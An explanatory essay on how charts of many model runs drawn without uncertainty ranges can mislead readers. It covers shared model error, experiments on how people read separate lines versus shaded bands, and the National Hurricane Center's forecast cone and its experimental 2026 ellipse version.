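# Charts of many model runs without uncertainty ranges, and how they mislead about particular future years

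## What a chart of many model runs shows and what it leaves out

An ensemble is a set of model runs or projections of the same quantity, and each one is called a member. Forecasters often draw every member as a separate line on one chart. Weather forecasters call this a spaghetti diagram when the lines lie on a map and a plume diagram when they run along a time axis. Hurricane forecasters, climate scientists, epidemiologists, central bankers and people who forecast the arrival of advanced AI all publish similar charts, some with dots instead of lines. Many of these charts have no range showing how likely the real outcome is to fall where the lines are.

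Penn State's *Ensemble Forecasting*, a page from a meteorology course, describes a typical case from September 2018. It shows a plume diagram of forecast rainfall for University Park, Pennsylvania, ahead of the remnants of Tropical Storm Gordon. Each line gave the cumulative rainfall in one model run over about three days. The lowest ended a little under three inches and the highest near eight, with an average just above five. The campus got 5.84 inches, so the forecast did well. But the chart didn't show how often actual rainfall stays within the range of such runs, which anyone planning for a flood needs to know.

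A projection is what a model gives under stated assumptions, such as a path of future greenhouse gas emissions. It becomes a forecast only if someone says how likely the outcome is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, makes this distinction in its glossary, *AR6 WGI Annex VII*. A climate prediction estimates how the climate will actually evolve, while a climate projection depends on a scenario that may never come about. One chart can mix lines that rest on different scenarios. *Framing, Context and Methods*, by Chen, Rojas and colleagues, describes projections for 2041–2060 in which the slowest-warming run under very high emissions warms less than the fastest-warming run under very low emissions. The IPCC's assessment assigns no probabilities to those emission paths, so the full bundle of lines has none either.

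Spread is how far apart the members are at a given date, measured for example by their standard deviation. A prediction interval is a range that the forecaster says will contain the real outcome with a given probability; "uncertainty range" and "error bar" are looser names for it. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so 90% ranges contain the outcome about 90% of the time. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) explain in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* that calibration has to be judged from a collection of forecasts and outcomes rather than from a single outcome.

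A stated uncertainty range can be too narrow. The statistician Rob Hyndman reports in *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) that for one common family of time-series models, intervals meant to contain 95% of outcomes may contain only 71% to 87%. The formulas behind such intervals leave out some sources of error, possibly including the choice of model and changes in the process behind the data. The spread of lines on a chart without ranges can also understate uncertainty, by an amount that depends on how the ensemble was made.

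### What each kind of ensemble samples

The simplest method is to run one model many times from slightly different starting states. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny initial differences grow until the runs have little in common from day to day. Their spread reflects internal variability, the fluctuations that would happen even if nothing outside the climate system changed. These can be large. Chen and colleagues describe two runs of the same model, under the same emissions, whose temperatures for northern South America in 2081–2100 differ by 1 °C because of internal variability alone. But every run uses the same model, so a flaw in how it represents clouds would affect every line on the chart.

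Modellers can also keep the same model and vary its parameters, the internal numbers that nobody knows exactly. In an epidemic model, one parameter might be how many people a patient infects. The spread of the runs then reflects uncertainty about those numbers. Chen and colleagues caution that this estimate of uncertainty still depends on the design of the underlying model and may well be too low.

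In a multi-model ensemble, several teams run their own models with the same inputs, so the spread also reflects differences in model design. This is probably the most informative of the usual climate ensembles, but the existing models are not a random sample of the models that people could build. Many share code and assumptions, so they can make the same errors.

Finally, the members can be forecasters, each a person or team that submits a projection based on its own data, methods and judgement. The scatter shows how much the forecasters disagree, and they can disagree very little even when every one of them is very unsure.

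All four methods leave out systematic model errors, which the IPCC glossary lists as the part of the uncertainty that climate ensembles do not address. The glossary recommends comparing simulations with observations where observations exist, but there are none yet for a date decades ahead.

### Spread plus shared error

The missing part is shared error, meaning error common to all members, which their spread cannot reveal. A small formula shows how much it can matter. Let S² be the variance of the members, which is the square of their spread. Suppose that all the members are also wrong together by some unknown amount, as likely to be too high as too low, with variance B². Then the variance of the real outcome around the ensemble mean is roughly

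S² + B²

and the chart shows only S². A common error moves every line up or down by the same amount and leaves the gaps between the lines as they were.

This simplification treats the shared error as independent of the differences between members and assumes that, apart from the common shift, reality behaves like one more member. It also ignores the error in the ensemble mean itself. With n members, the first term should be S² × (n + 1)/n, which is the expected squared error Dirkson and Buehner give for the case without shared error. This correction raises the first term by a fifth for five members, but by only 2% for fifty.

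In an invented example, five models give warming in 2040 of 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 °C. Their mean is 1.54 °C and their standard deviation is about 0.11 °C. If that spread were the whole uncertainty and the distribution were normal, the 90% range would be about 1.35 to 1.73 °C, close to what a reader would estimate from the lines by eye. If the models also share an error with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, the variance becomes 0.013 + 0.09 = 0.103, the standard deviation becomes 0.32 °C, and the 90% range becomes about 1.0 to 2.1 °C. That range is more than three times as wide as the bundle of lines, and the shared error, which the chart doesn't show, accounts for almost nine-tenths of the variance.

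More runs would not help, because even a thousand would give a precise estimate of S² but leave B² unchanged. Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2017), in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, make this point against an older statistical approach that treats each climate model as the truth plus an independent error. Under that approach, researchers could learn the future climate as precisely as they liked by adding models, which Sansom and colleagues call "unsupportable" because all the models share errors.

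Weather forecasts can be checked within days, and they give some evidence that the spread among model runs is too small. *Additive Model Perturbations Scaled by Physical Tendencies for Use in Ensemble Prediction* (2023) covers ten-member forecasts of air temperature near the ground. If reality had behaved like an eleventh member, the typical error of the ensemble mean would have exceeded the spread by about 5%, but the actual gap was much larger. Errors in the observations account for some of the gap, so it isn't all shared model error. However, the random changes that produced the different members average to zero, so they cannot represent a bias in the model.

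B is hard to choose. One approach, which Sansom and colleagues take from Rougier and colleagues, is to multiply the spread by a factor, with 1.2 suggested for surface temperature. In the example above, this would widen the first 90% range only to about 1.3 to 1.8 °C, because the original spread is small. Rougier and colleagues also proposed adding a separate variance to guard against overconfidence when models agree closely, and B² serves that purpose here. Both the factor and the added variance are hard to estimate. Sansom and colleagues say that measuring the shared error of climate models directly would take an extremely long record, and they fix the multiplier in advance. A value of B like 0.3 °C is therefore partly a judgement that people can reasonably dispute, but leaving B out amounts to setting it to zero, which is much harder to defend.

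### Three misreadings

Lines that lie close together on a chart can make a forecast look more certain than it is. The Penn State course teaches that similar runs justify relatively high confidence. This is partly true in day-to-day weather forecasting, where the spread changes from one forecast to the next and forecasters can compare it with its usual size. But the link between spread and accuracy is weaker than it seems. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, argue that even an ensemble that samples every source of error correctly need not show a high correlation between spread and skill, and that spread is most useful as a guide when it is unusually large or small. Spread is even less related to accuracy when the models share most of their error. If the five models above had all given exactly 1.54 °C, the 90% range would still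 have been about a degree wide.

The outcome can fall outside the outer lines even when the runs share no error, so it is also a mistake to read the highest run as the worst case. If reality behaves like one more run, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and with n runs, two of the n + 1 places lie beyond the outer lines. With five runs, the outcome falls outside one time in three. It takes nineteen runs for the outer lines to form a 90% range, so the probability they cover depends on how many runs the chart includes. Shared error raises the chance of an outcome outside the lines, which would be nearly two in three in the temperature example. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives another reason for caution: limited resources keep any multi-model ensemble from covering all the ways to build a model.

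Readers of a rising line often want to know its crossing year, the year in which it first passes a stated threshold. One such year can look like a confident prediction because the average line crosses there, or because the publisher has labelled it or put it in a title. Suppose that the five models above all warm by 0.025 °C a year. Their lines cross 2 °C between 2052 and 2064, and their average crosses in 2058. Each tenth of a degree of error moves the crossing by four years. If the shared error stays the same size, the 90% range for the crossing year runs from the late 2030s to about 2080, and 2058 has a probability of about 3%, even though it is the most likely single year. Real runs also fluctuate, so the date of a first crossing depends partly on chance. More generally, according to the IPCC glossary's entry for "chaotic", the state of a chaotic system at a specific future time is hard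 to predict, even where its statistics are not.

Picking out one run has the same drawback. *Spaghetti Maps*, a training guide for forecasters from the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), warns against choosing a single run as the "model of the day", because the run that does best now may do worse later. The guide also teaches forecasters to estimate probabilities by counting lines. If 8 of 24 runs put a boundary north of a town, the estimated chance is 33%. That estimate is fair if reality behaves like another run, but it can be badly off if the runs share a sizeable error.

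### Why forecasters draw the lines anyway

The individual lines are still useful because they contain information that a mean and a shaded band leave out, most importantly clustering. NCEP's *Spaghetti Diagrams*, a guide from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, gives an example from a forecast for the area off the US East Coast. Three runs had a deep, slow trough of low pressure, and five had a shallower one that moved faster. Anyone who saw only the mean and the spread would have forecast something in between and missed that there were two groups. The mean was also smoother than any of the runs, because averaging removes the features on which they differ.

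Lines also show timing and shape. UCAR points out that forecasters can easily see from them how much the runs differ in the strength of a weather system. They can also estimate differences in when it arrives, although these are sometimes hard to tell apart from differences in its location. A band gives a low and a high value for each date but doesn't show which values belong to the same run. If every run has one sharp peak but the peaks fall in different weeks, a band can't show that each run has a sharp peak.

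Modellers can also have an honest reason for leaving the range off. Drawing the runs reports only what the model produced, but a prediction interval requires a view about B, and often nobody has a good one. A shaded band that covers only the spread would also leave out B while looking more authoritative, and experiments show that readers misinterpret bands too. NCEP recommends using the lines together with charts of the mean and spread, and lists as one disadvantage of the lines that forecasters need additional information to interpret them well. Professional forecasters usually have that information, including a record of the model's past performance, but most other people who see the chart don't.

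## What readers take from separate lines and from shaded ranges

Several research teams have shown people the same forecasts as separate lines and as shaded ranges, and compared what they took away. People who saw lines usually had a more accurate idea of how the forecasts were distributed. When one team checked readers' predictions against real outcomes, those who saw lines were more accurate there too. These results challenge the view that a chart of many runs misleads because it lacks a range. But most of the ranges in these experiments summarised the same forecasts as the lines, so they also left out error common to all the forecasts. The experiments provide good evidence about how people read a distribution, but almost none about what happens when that distribution is itself too narrow.

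### Twenty-two climate models and the year 2099

Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*. They recruited 480 US adults online and analysed the answers of 440. The charts showed projections of global temperature to 2099 from 22 climate models. Some participants saw all 22 lines, and some saw nine lines that the researchers picked to cover the same spread. Others saw a median line inside a shaded 95% range, with or without a 50% range inside it. Papers in this field usually call these ranges confidence intervals.

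The researchers also made three artificial sets of projections with the same general trend: one evenly spread, one bell-shaped (a normal distribution) and one split into two clusters. Each participant saw one kind of chart and one set of projections, under low, intermediate and high emissions, and answered three questions. They chose which of several bundles of lines best matched the whole chart, which row of dots best matched the projections for 2099, and which of two high points was a realistic upper limit.

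On the first question, people who saw 22 lines did better than people who saw either kind of range, for all four sets of projections. The gap was largest for the evenly spread set, where the probability of a right answer was 64 percentage points higher with 22 lines than with the double range. According to the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference is between 43 and 81 points (the 95% credible interval). People who saw nine lines also tended to do better than those who saw ranges, but less consistently.

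The results for 2099 were weaker. The 22 lines had a clear advantage in only three of the eight comparisons: both comparisons for the evenly spread set, and the real climate projections against the double range. The other five estimates also favoured the lines, but their credible intervals included zero. These included the comparison that matters most in practice, the real projections against a plain 95% range. With nine lines and two clusters, the estimates favoured the ranges by 2 and 5 points, but they were too uncertain to show much.

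The form of the answers may explain the difference. The options for the first question were themselves bundles of lines, so people who had just looked at lines could match one picture to another. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped them. The advantage shrank for the question about 2099, where the options were dots, though a single year may also be harder to read. A band around a median also shows little about the shape of the distribution, because two clusters and an even spread can have the same 95% range. People who saw the bands often had to guess, which helps explain their wrong answers.

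When the projections were not bell-shaped, people who saw the double range picked the bell-shaped answer more often than people who saw lines, clearly so in 10 of 12 comparisons. With the plain 95% range, the effect was clear in only 6 of 12. For the real projections in 2099, the share of bell-shaped answers was an estimated 5 points higher with the plain range than with 22 lines, with a credible interval from −11 to 20. When the projections were bell-shaped, people who saw ranges recognised this less often than people who saw lines, which the researchers had not predicted. So ranges don't reliably make people see a bell curve. It seems more likely that people often guess a bell curve when they can't see the shape.

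The 2099 question was also only about the spread of projected temperatures in one year, which is a vertical slice through the chart. Readers of a rising line often want to know when it will pass a certain level, such as 2 °C of warming. That requires a horizontal slice, the spread of crossing years at one temperature, and none of the experiments described here tested whether people could estimate it. The year 2099 was also the last on the chart, where the lines end and their positions are presumably easiest to see. The spread in a year nearer the middle of the chart could be harder to judge.

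### The edge as a limit

The third question had the most consistent result. It asked people to choose between two points, one at or above the highest projection and the other slightly below it. In all 16 comparisons, people who saw lines chose the higher point much more often than people who saw ranges. This is probably because both groups took the outermost part of the drawing as the limit of what could happen, and the shaded range ended lower than the lines did.

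The shaded range therefore gave people a narrower idea of the future, but people who saw lines also relied on an edge, which was only somewhat further out. If reality behaves like a 23rd model, it will fall outside all 22 lines about 9% of the time, and more often if the models share an error. A "95%" range that lies inside the outer lines is therefore too narrow for a 23rd model, even without shared error. The lines in the nine-line chart span about the same range as all 22, but readers can't tell from the chart how many runs that span is based on.

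*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people decided whether to cut off electricity before high winds could start a fire. They acted more cautiously when the chart showed a 95% range than when it showed a 50% range, which suggests that they looked at whether the band touched the danger line. People also react strongly to the boundaries of ranges on hurricane maps, such as the forecast cone, whose width is based on past forecast errors. But Zou and colleagues note that viewers of hurricane ranges still think of the likelihood as falling off gradually inside and outside the boundary.

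Error bars also mislead readers. In *Improving the visual communication of environmental model projections* (2021), Bannister, Blackwell and colleagues surveyed 380 people, half of whom considered themselves scientists. They drew the projections of 15 climate models in ten ways and asked participants for the average, lowest and highest projected warming. One dot chart had bars showing the standard deviation, so participants could not read the lowest and highest values from it. Fewer than 10% recognised this. The others may have mistaken the ends of the bars for the extremes, and they remained fairly confident. Most of these people had university degrees, so a lack of education does little to explain the result.

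Participants in the same survey had trouble quantifying the uncertainty with the two line charts, probably because too many marks overlapped. Bannister and colleagues recommend line charts only where overlap is unlikely to be a problem. Another dot chart ranked first for accuracy, for confidence and ease, and for preference.

Designers can also change where the spread of lines seems to end by making some lines fainter. In a second experiment, Zou and colleagues analysed answers from 796 people who saw versions of the nine-line chart. Projections that lay close to many others in 2099 were drawn with thicker or more opaque lines, and isolated projections with thinner or fainter ones. This hardly affected how well people recognised the distribution, and only one of 60 comparisons with the unweighted chart showed a clear improvement.

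Fading did affect the upper limit. With the two-cluster projections, the second-faintest setting lowered the probability of choosing the higher point by 23 percentage points (credible interval 4 to 43). Somewhat oddly, the faintest setting had a smaller and less certain effect. Thinner lines had no consistent effect. Only 2% of participants said they couldn't see the two faintest lines, so most apparently saw them and took them to be less plausible.

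Drawing some runs faintly is useful if those runs are less likely. The experiment weighted runs only by agreement between projections, which the researchers chose as a convenient test case, not as a measure of quality. Climate scientists who weight models look at past performance and independence. Agreement can be a poor substitute for these, since models that share code may agree for that reason and would then get the boldest lines.

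### Lines as votes

Readers of separate lines also tend to treat a cluster of lines as a majority. Sarma, Hedayati and Kay tested this in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (2025), using an imaginary aid budget for alpaca farmers in Peru. Blankets for a night cost $1,000, and a freezing night without them cost $5,000, so sending blankets made sense once the chance of freezing reached 20%. Participants saw either several forecasts for the same night, each drawn as a probability curve, or only the outer bounds of the set.

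When the forecasts were evenly spread, people gave extra weight to the worst one, whichever display they saw. When most of the forecasts clustered near one end, people mainly followed the cluster and tended to discount the outlier, although on average they remained somewhat cautious. Following the cluster is sensible if the forecasters worked independently but a mistake if they all used the same data and assumptions, and readers can't tell which is true from the lines alone.

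Some readers don't combine the forecasts on a chart. Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts*, ran two experiments with 500 people each. Many participants tried to average the forecasts by eye, but others chose one and ignored the rest. Some relied on accidental features of the drawing, such as the point where two lines crossed or the caps at the ends of the bars. The charts showed only two or four forecasts, so crowding doesn't explain why people chose just one.

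### How many lines, and whom readers trust

The number of lines also matters. In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2022), 200 people each saw 16 charts of forecast Covid-19 deaths in the United States, based on real forecasts from November 2021. The charts showed a median line alone, 2 to 15 forecasts, or a median with a 95% range. Participants rated their trust in each chart from 0 to 100 and said whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks.

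People trusted the range most, by about 10 points over the single line and 18 to 36 points over the charts with several forecasts. Trust in those charts rose with the number of lines and levelled off somewhere between six and nine. But the range and the single line were among the charts least likely to lead people to the right answer about the trend. Deaths fell by 32% in those two weeks, from 8,457 a week to 5,716, and people more often expected a fall when they saw several lines, except when there were two or four.

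One objection is that the lines in this experiment covered a different range of outcomes from the band. A second experiment, with 299 people, answered this by using lines that roughly matched the band's width, and the band again did worse than every chart with several lines. But there was still only one outcome to predict, so a chart that made people expect falling deaths in every situation would have scored well. As with calibration, judging a display properly takes many forecasts and many outcomes.

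In the second experiment, participants' answers also depended on which lines the chart included. On a scale from −1 for falling to +1 for rising, the average answer was −0.22 for people who saw the basic charts and −0.05 for people whose charts added a worst-case forecast. Adding a best-case forecast hardly changed the average. Padilla and colleagues tested worst cases because people at a government agency said they needed them for planning. That is a good reason to show one, even though it moved readers' answers away from what happened.

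In the second experiment, where the lines were closer together, people asked to count the lines on charts with 10 to 15 of them came within one of the right number only about 60% of the time. So counting lines to estimate a probability, as weather forecasters do, would be unreliable for many readers of a crowded chart.

In a third experiment, 800 people saw the same shaded range with one of four labels, 99%, 95%, 50% or 25%. Trust stayed high even for the ranges labelled 50% and 25%. The question was about trust in the chart, and someone could reasonably trust an honest 25% range as much as an honest 95% one. The result therefore doesn't prove that people misjudged the probability, though it suggests that they may have paid little attention to the percentage.

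Hu, Endert and Xiong (2026) point out in *Interaction Modulates Visual Interpretation and Trust in Uncertainty Visualizations* that the evidence on trust is mixed. Some studies find more trust in simple charts with one clear pattern, while others find benefits from showing uncertainty openly. Two large experiments by Zou, Padilla and others, described next, found few differences in trust between lines and ranges, but each person saw only one kind of chart. Perhaps a tidy range looks especially trustworthy when people compare it directly with many overlapping lines, as they did in 2021, and less so when it's the only chart they see.

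### Readers' predictions against real outcomes

*Striking a Balance* (2026), by Zou, Wu, Fygenson and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether people form a realistic idea of the future. The researchers used five sets of real Covid-19 death forecasts, each with 24 to 44 forecasts, but told participants only that the forecasts concerned "a type of disease". Participants marked the number of deaths they expected in four weeks and the range they thought possible. The researchers checked whether the actual number fell inside that range. They analysed responses from 695 people in the first experiment and 389 in the second.

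The odds that the range a reader marked contained the outcome were about 45% lower with a shaded range than with all the lines, and about 80% lower with a single line for the mean. People who saw only the mean also marked much narrower ranges, 90 pixels high on average compared with 164 for people who saw eight selected lines, and were more surprised by the outcome. The results for the mean alone are the clearest evidence here that leaving out every sign of uncertainty misleads people.

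People who saw the shaded range marked ranges about as wide as those of people who saw all the lines, but placed them less accurately. This is probably partly due to the choice of cases. The researchers classified the outcome as in line with the forecasts in only one of the five sets, and in that set every kind of chart worked well. A chart that keeps outlying forecasts visible has an advantage when the outliers turn out to be right, but it is hard to tell from five cases how large that advantage would be over a long, ordinary run of forecasts.

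The best chart overall showed eight lines. To choose them, the researchers grouped the forecasts by where they ended and drew one from each group, keeping outliers as groups of their own. People's best guesses were closer to the outcome with this chart than with a chart of all the lines, and a repeat in the second experiment found the same, though the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Another design, which joined clusters of forecasts with line segments, more than doubled the odds that readers' ranges contained the outcome compared with all the lines. Readers marked wider ranges with this design, which was apparently warranted, but they rated the chart as less accurate and less trustworthy.

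*Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions* (2018) covers a case where the spread of the lines is close to the real uncertainty. Non-experts saw the early growth of three-month-old babies and predicted their length at age two. The forecast for each baby consisted of the actual growth curves of 20 similar children. Some charts showed all 20 curves, and six other designs summarised them with a mean and standard deviation. Participants then compared their prediction with the population average or the normal range. The summary charts led them to substantially overestimate probabilities, while showing all 20 curves gave the smallest overall bias. People with weaker number skills had larger biases.

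These 20 lines were records of real children, so they had no model error in common. If separate lines show their spread well, they should do so here. Lines from 20 climate models that share assumptions could be just as easy to read and still give readers a much worse idea of what will happen.

### Why authors leave the range out

Charts without ranges are common even when uncertainty is the main news. The 2021 survey *Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations* included 57 charts with forecasts, of which 29 had intervals. The other 28 had no range, but 14 of them compared several models or scenarios and 5 mentioned the uncertainty in words. The remaining 9 gave no indication of it.

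Authors can have decent reasons for leaving out uncertainty ranges. Some want to compare forecasts that rest on different assumptions, and a single band hides which forecast came from where. Others worry about losing readers. Padilla and colleagues cite research in which too much visual information confused people, and other work in which openness about uncertainty led to speculation and mistrust. Their own results give authors who want a trusted chart a reason to draw a single line, even though a single line conveyed the trend poorly. Authors who want to change people's sense of danger have a reason to show several forecasts instead. *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* (Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues, 2022), a larger project with 2,549 participants, found that charts with several forecasts were the most likely to change what people believed about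 their risk from Covid-19.

Zou and colleagues also interviewed three experts who work with several forecasts at once. One said that readers given a value and its uncertainty often don't know whether the uncertainty shows the full range of results or a statistical summary. Another said that people often look at one scenario because they have no time for more. Both comments suggest that a range without an explanation may not help readers much.

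Some authors have no good estimate of the shared error to draw a range from. But according to Fygenson and colleagues, people who see no stated uncertainty often supply their own, and their assumptions vary widely and may not fit the evidence.

### Are ranges worse than no ranges?

The case against shaded ranges is stronger than many statisticians would expect. A band hides the shape of the distribution, so readers may assume a bell curve. They treat its edge as a limit and may pay little attention to the percentage on the label. They can trust a band more than any other chart and still make worse predictions from it. Training doesn't reliably help, and Padilla and colleagues note that experts misread intervals too. A band that covers only the spread of the runs also has the false authority described earlier. On this view, authors should show a few well-chosen lines so that readers can see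 how the runs differ.

One argument for ranges is that separate lines can't show all of the uncertainty, even to a perfect reader. In the earlier example of five climate models with a shared error, a reader who judged the spread of the lines exactly right would arrive at a "90%" range that contained the outcome only about 44% of the time. Better line charts would make readers more likely to reach this wrong answer. Readers can learn that it is wrong only from something beyond the lines, such as a wider range. People also treat the outer lines as limits and clusters of lines as votes for an outcome, so a chart without a range still influences their judgement.

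If one has to choose, I think the second argument matters more for long-range projections, where shared error may be most of the uncertainty. The first argument is better for forecasts with little shared error, like the growth charts. But much of the evidence against ranges concerns ranges that are too narrow, hide the shape, or carry a label people overlook. That evidence gives good reason to draw some of the lines along with a well-calibrated range, but little reason to leave the range out.

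None of these studies gave one group the lines and another group a range widened for shared error, and then scored both groups against many real outcomes. Such an experiment would settle more of these questions. Padilla and colleagues used a published prediction interval for Covid-19 deaths, but they asked about trust and the direction of the trend. *Striking a Balance* scored readers' ranges against outcomes, but its band summarised the same forecasts as the lines. Neither study tested lines drawn inside a wider range, which would be an obvious compromise.

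Readers tend to treat the edge of a shaded range as a limit. When the range is too narrow, they dismiss outcomes that are quite possible. A wide, well-calibrated range would lead them to take more of those outcomes seriously, which is some reason for optimism about using one. They might still treat its edge as absolute, however, and they might trust the chart less.

When forecasters can't quantify the shared error, they can still say how much they trust the model. Fygenson and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 923 people in total, who saw wind forecasts with a shaded range and decided whether to switch off an electrical circuit. Stating the forecasters' confidence, for example as "low" or "high", changed people's decisions, and several designs that used symbols or changes to the band had similar effects. So readers take account of doubts that the range doesn't include. But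 they can't tell from "low confidence" whether the range should be a tenth wider or three times as wide, and that difference matters for the five climate models.

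## Hurricane tracks: a range built from past errors

In early September 2017 Hurricane Irma was a Category 5 storm in the northeast Caribbean, and nobody knew yet whether it would hit Florida. *The importance of ensemble techniques for operational space weather forecasting* (Murray, 2018) reproduces two forecast maps from 6 September side by side. The South Florida Water Management District's spaghetti map shows many runs from that day's models as separate lines, while the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) map shows a cone that widens along the forecast track. NHC based the cone's width on the errors in its own forecasts over the previous five years, so the cone reflects errors that all the models share, which the lines can't show.

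### The dispute over the Irma maps

Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, shared a spaghetti map of Irma on Twitter. The meteorologist Eric Berger singled it out in an Ars Technica article about why people shouldn't take such maps at face value. Manning, in *Hurricane Irma's Path*, agreed with Berger and told readers to stop looking at the maps altogether.

One problem with spaghetti maps is that every model gets a line, however poor its record. Models can differ greatly in skill. When NOAA, the agency that includes NHC, compared track forecasts for Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, a Google DeepMind model did considerably better than all the other individual models, and NHC's official forecast beat nearly all of them. Readers need to know which lines come from the better models, but many maps have no labels, or only codes such as "GDMI". Some also include simple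 reference methods, such as a line that just extends the storm's current motion, which forecasters use as benchmarks for the real models. An outlying line may be a serious warning or a benchmark that nobody expects to be right.

Forecasters still have good reasons to look at the lines. Roeder (2014), in *Spaghetti plots help track hurricanes*, calls the maps a powerful tool because a tight cluster of tracks gives meteorologists more confidence in the final forecast. Even the weaker models can add information. Murray cites a study of Atlantic storms in 1995–96 in which an ensemble of models had 48-hour errors 20% smaller than those of the best single model. But readers can't learn from either argument how far the storm is likely to stray from the lines. Estimating that requires comparing old forecasts with what the storms did.

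### How NHC draws the cone

Before 2002, maps from the National Hurricane Center (NHC) showed the official forecast as a single line. In 2002, NHC introduced a cone based on its past forecast errors. It describes the current method in *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*. To get the width at three days, for example, NHC measures how far each of its official three-day forecasts from the past five years was from the storm's actual centre. It then finds the distance that two-thirds of these errors fall within, which is 95 nautical miles (176 km) for the Atlantic in 2026. NHC draws a circle with that radius around the position it forecasts for day three.

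It does the same for seven other times, from 12 hours ahead, where the radius is 25 nautical miles, to five days ahead, where it is 200. The cone is the area these circles sweep out along the track. The eastern Pacific has its own error record, and its five-day circle has a radius of only 138 nautical miles.

With this method, NHC doesn't have to estimate the shared error separately, because the distance between a forecast and the real storm already reflects bad observations, forecasters' mistakes and flaws common to all the models.

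NHC originally used the average error over ten years and switched to the present rule in 2007. Under this rule, the storm's centre should be outside any given circle about one time in three, and a whole track leaves the cone more often than that. In a survey of more than 2,800 Floridians, nearly half wrongly thought the cone contained every possible track (Henson, 2026, *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season*).

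The cone also covers only the path of the storm's centre. In 2022 the official forecast put Hurricane Ian's landfall near Tampa Bay, but less than 36 hours later the storm came ashore near Fort Myers, towards the right-hand edge of the cone. Its surge caused major flooding as far south as Naples, well outside the cone. So even a perfectly calibrated range for the centre would be a poor guide to who is in danger.

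A wider cone would surprise fewer people, but it would also put more people inside it year after year without much happening to them. Henson describes the two-thirds rule as a compromise between these problems.

### The experimental cone of 2026

A storm can arrive earlier or later than forecast (an along-track error) or pass to the left or right of the forecast line (a cross-track error). A circle allows equally for both. But Robbie Berg, who coordinates NHC's public warnings, told Henson that most of the error at four or five days is in timing, so a circle big enough for the timing errors is wider across the track than it needs to be.

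In 2026 NHC began issuing an experimental cone alongside the usual one. It uses ellipses instead of circles, with one axis for along-track error and the other for cross-track error. It is designed to contain the storm's centre 90% of the time instead of 67%. According to Berg, these changes make the cone longer but not much wider.

An invented example shows how that is possible. Suppose that five-day errors along and across the track are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 175 and 93 nautical miles respectively. A circle that contains the storm's centre two-thirds of the time then needs a radius of about 200 nautical miles, which matches NHC's five-day circle for 2026. A 90% circle would need a radius of about 310, making the cone about 50% wider at that point. A 90% ellipse would reach about 375 nautical miles ahead of and behind the forecast position but only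 200 to either side, so the cone would be no wider there than it is now.

The National Hurricane Center says the lengths of the ellipse's axes are "based on" the 90th percentile of the errors in each direction, and it expects the storm's centre to stay within each ellipse 90% of the time. In the example, an ellipse that used exactly the two 90th percentiles would contain the centre only about 74% of the time, because the errors in both directions have to be small enough at once. Both axes would have to be about 30% longer to reach 90%. NHC may well have allowed for this, but its public notices don't explain how, so it would be useful to check the ellipses against real storms.

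NHC took comments on the new cone until 30 November 2026 and doesn't appear to have published an evaluation by early December. There were also few Atlantic storms to check the cone against. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named storms there, compared with an average of fourteen, and only one hurricane, Isaias, compared with an average of seven. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports 20 named storms in the eastern Pacific. If those 30 storms gave one independent test each, the measured share inside a true 90% ellipse would typically be off by five or six percentage points. Thirty tests would probably be enough to tell 90% from 74%, but not from 85%. Many storms also end too soon to test a five-day forecast.

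### One width for easy and hard storms

The cone can have the right width on average and still be too wide or too narrow for almost every storm. Suppose half of all storms are easy to forecast and half are hard, and errors are typically 1.7 times as large for the hard ones. A circle that contains two-thirds of all positions might then contain the centre about 85% of the time for easy storms and 48% for hard ones. NHC would still find the overall coverage it promised, but people in the path of a hard storm could rely on the cone much less than the average implies.

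Ensemble spread can help here because it changes from storm to storm. When the winds that steer a hurricane are weak, small differences between runs can send it in quite different directions, and the lines fan out. They can also split into groups, which a cone around one central track can't show. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, where runs from the main European ensemble formed several distinct clusters a few days ahead. But if the runs share errors, the spread may be too small for every storm, whether easy or hard to forecast.

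A single storm can't show which guide is better. The models disagreed widely about Melissa because the steering currents were weak and it was unclear how quickly the storm would develop. Yet four days before landfall, NHC forecast a track over western Jamaica with an error of only 11 nautical miles. Such a small error is consistent with a wide spread, because some forecasts should be very accurate even when the models disagree.

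### Checking the spread against outcomes

The most direct check is to measure how far the ensemble mean was from the outcome in past forecasts, then compare the typical error with the typical spread of the members. After a small correction for the number of members, the ratio of spread to error should be 1. If the mean is typically off by 60 nautical miles and the spread is 45, the ratio is 0.75 and the ensemble is too narrow.

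Some of that gap may come from bias. If an ensemble always puts storms 40 nautical miles too far west, its error grows but its spread doesn't change. Dirkson and Buehner note that such a bias looks just like a lack of spread in this comparison. Forecasters should therefore remove the bias before comparing the two, and subtract the error in the observations too.

A rank histogram gives more detail. Forecasters sort the members of each forecast from lowest to highest and count how often the outcome lands in each place among them. With nine members there are ten possible places, and if the outcome behaves like another member, it should land in each about 10% of the time, making the histogram flat. A U shape means the outcome fell below or above all the members too often, so the spread is too small. A dome means the spread is too large, and a slope means the forecasts are biased.

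Forecasters can also count how often the outcome falls inside a stated range. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) includes such a count for tropical cyclone intensity, using five versions of an AI model trained from different random starting points. Ranges based on the spread among the five contained far too few of the outcomes. The five versions had the same design, so they probably shared errors.

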